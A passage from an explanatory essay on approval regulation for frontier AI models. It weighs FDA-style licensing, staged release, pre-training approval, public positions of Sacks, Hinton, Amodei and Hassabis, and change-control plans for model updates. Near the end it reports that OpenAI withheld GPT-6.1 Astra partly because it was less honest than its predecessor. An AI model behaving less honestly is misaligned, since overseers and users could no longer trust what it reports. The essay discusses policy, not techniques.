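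The second reason is the most serious for the worked example, which requires *p*. Bommasani and colleagues also note that experts disagree about how likely severe harms from AI are. If one reviewer estimates 1 percent and another 40, they can't use the formula to determine who is right. They would still have to decide, as would a developer without a regulator. In that situation they should rely more on questions they can answer, such as whether the developer can switch the model off and how many people it would reach before then.

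Staged release contains harm less reliably for AI than for drugs or reactors, because an AI model can harm people who don't use it. Restricting the number of patients limits how many people a bad drug can harm, and a reactor without fuel can't release radiation. But if one of 300 permitted users connects an AI agent to the internet, the agent could harm more than 300 people. An authority would therefore have to limit what the model can reach, as well as who can use it.

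Defenders of approval regulation accept some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for earnest consideration of an approval system, but also recommends steps it considers necessary before an authority could apply one to frontier models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further and argues that an AI scheme would necessarily be more flexible and agile than earlier ones, partly because agencies have the power to adapt their rules. "Necessarily" is too strong, since the FDA can also rewrite its guidance and still takes months to review a drug. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* is more persuasive about fairness, because a formal procedure would protect a developer that thinks an authority has treated it badly.

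Governments could also require approval before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a safety case for each one, and eventually perhaps need permission to begin. Approval before training would help with internal use, which approval at release doesn't cover. But the evidence would be much weaker, because reviewers would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

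At a G20 meeting in September 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called an "FDA for AI" a disaster. According to IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20*, he argued that companies introduce new models every two months, so models would wait in a long queue for approval. He also doubted that the young founders of Google and Meta could have gotten through an approval process in Washington. He was open to more disclosure and audits, and preferred to regulate products after they succeed and their effects are clearer.

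The number of files shouldn't be a problem. If six developers each submitted a model every two months, an authority would receive 36 a year, while the FDA's drug centre received about 250 applications a year, according to the study of its refusals. Finding reviewers could be harder because, as Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, most people who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Sacks's argument about speed is better than his argument about queues, because a three-month review makes no sense for a model that its developer will replace after two months.

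His point about young founders applies to a rule that covers everyone, but most proposals cover only the largest models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Waiting to see a product's effects also works only if the harm is reversible. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) argues for licensing on the ground that insurance and compensation funds rely on money making up for the damage, which it can't do after a catastrophe.

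Many prominent people in AI now want outside review, but they disagree about whether the reviewer should be able to block a release. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said drug companies have to do about $1 billion of work to convince the FDA, and that something similar was the least AI should have. Dario Amodei wants an agency modelled on the FAA that can block or reverse deployments. The evaluator that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 couldn't block deployments, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). TechCentral reports that Demis Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews up to 30 days before release, by a body that the AI companies fund. Under his plan, passing the reviews would become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable.

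Hassabis's proposal to start with a voluntary period would let the authority learn which tests work before it had to refuse anyone. But during that period, a developer with a worrying gap in its evidence could still release its model. The authority could instead have the power to refuse from the start and at first use it only in a few cases, such as open weights without a tampering test. Whoever holds that power could also abuse it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control.

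### Updates without a new application

The FDA already partly addresses Sacks's point about speed. Manufacturers want to keep improving the AI software in some medical devices, but a full application for each improvement would take too long. In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on how manufacturers can get planned changes authorised in their first application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024).

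The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides such a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application, but any other significant change may need one.

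Heron's developer could submit a similar plan, listing faster answers, new languages and fewer needless refusals as permitted changes. For each update, the developer would repeat the main safety tests and send the authority the results. An update would need a new review if it added tools, allowed longer unsupervised tasks, involved a large amount of extra training or raised Heron's biology score above an agreed limit.

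The plan should compare each update with the version the authority approved, not with the previous version. Suppose Heron scored 40 percent on a biology test at approval, and each update can raise that score by up to two points. After ten updates it could score 60 percent, even though no single change looked important.

Frontier models are harder to plan for than medical devices, because further training can change their behaviour unintentionally. GPT-6.1 Astra sounds like a minor update, but OpenAI withheld it partly because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra. A plan that permitted "minor updates" might have allowed its release, while one that required updates to be at least as honest as the approved version would have prevented it.
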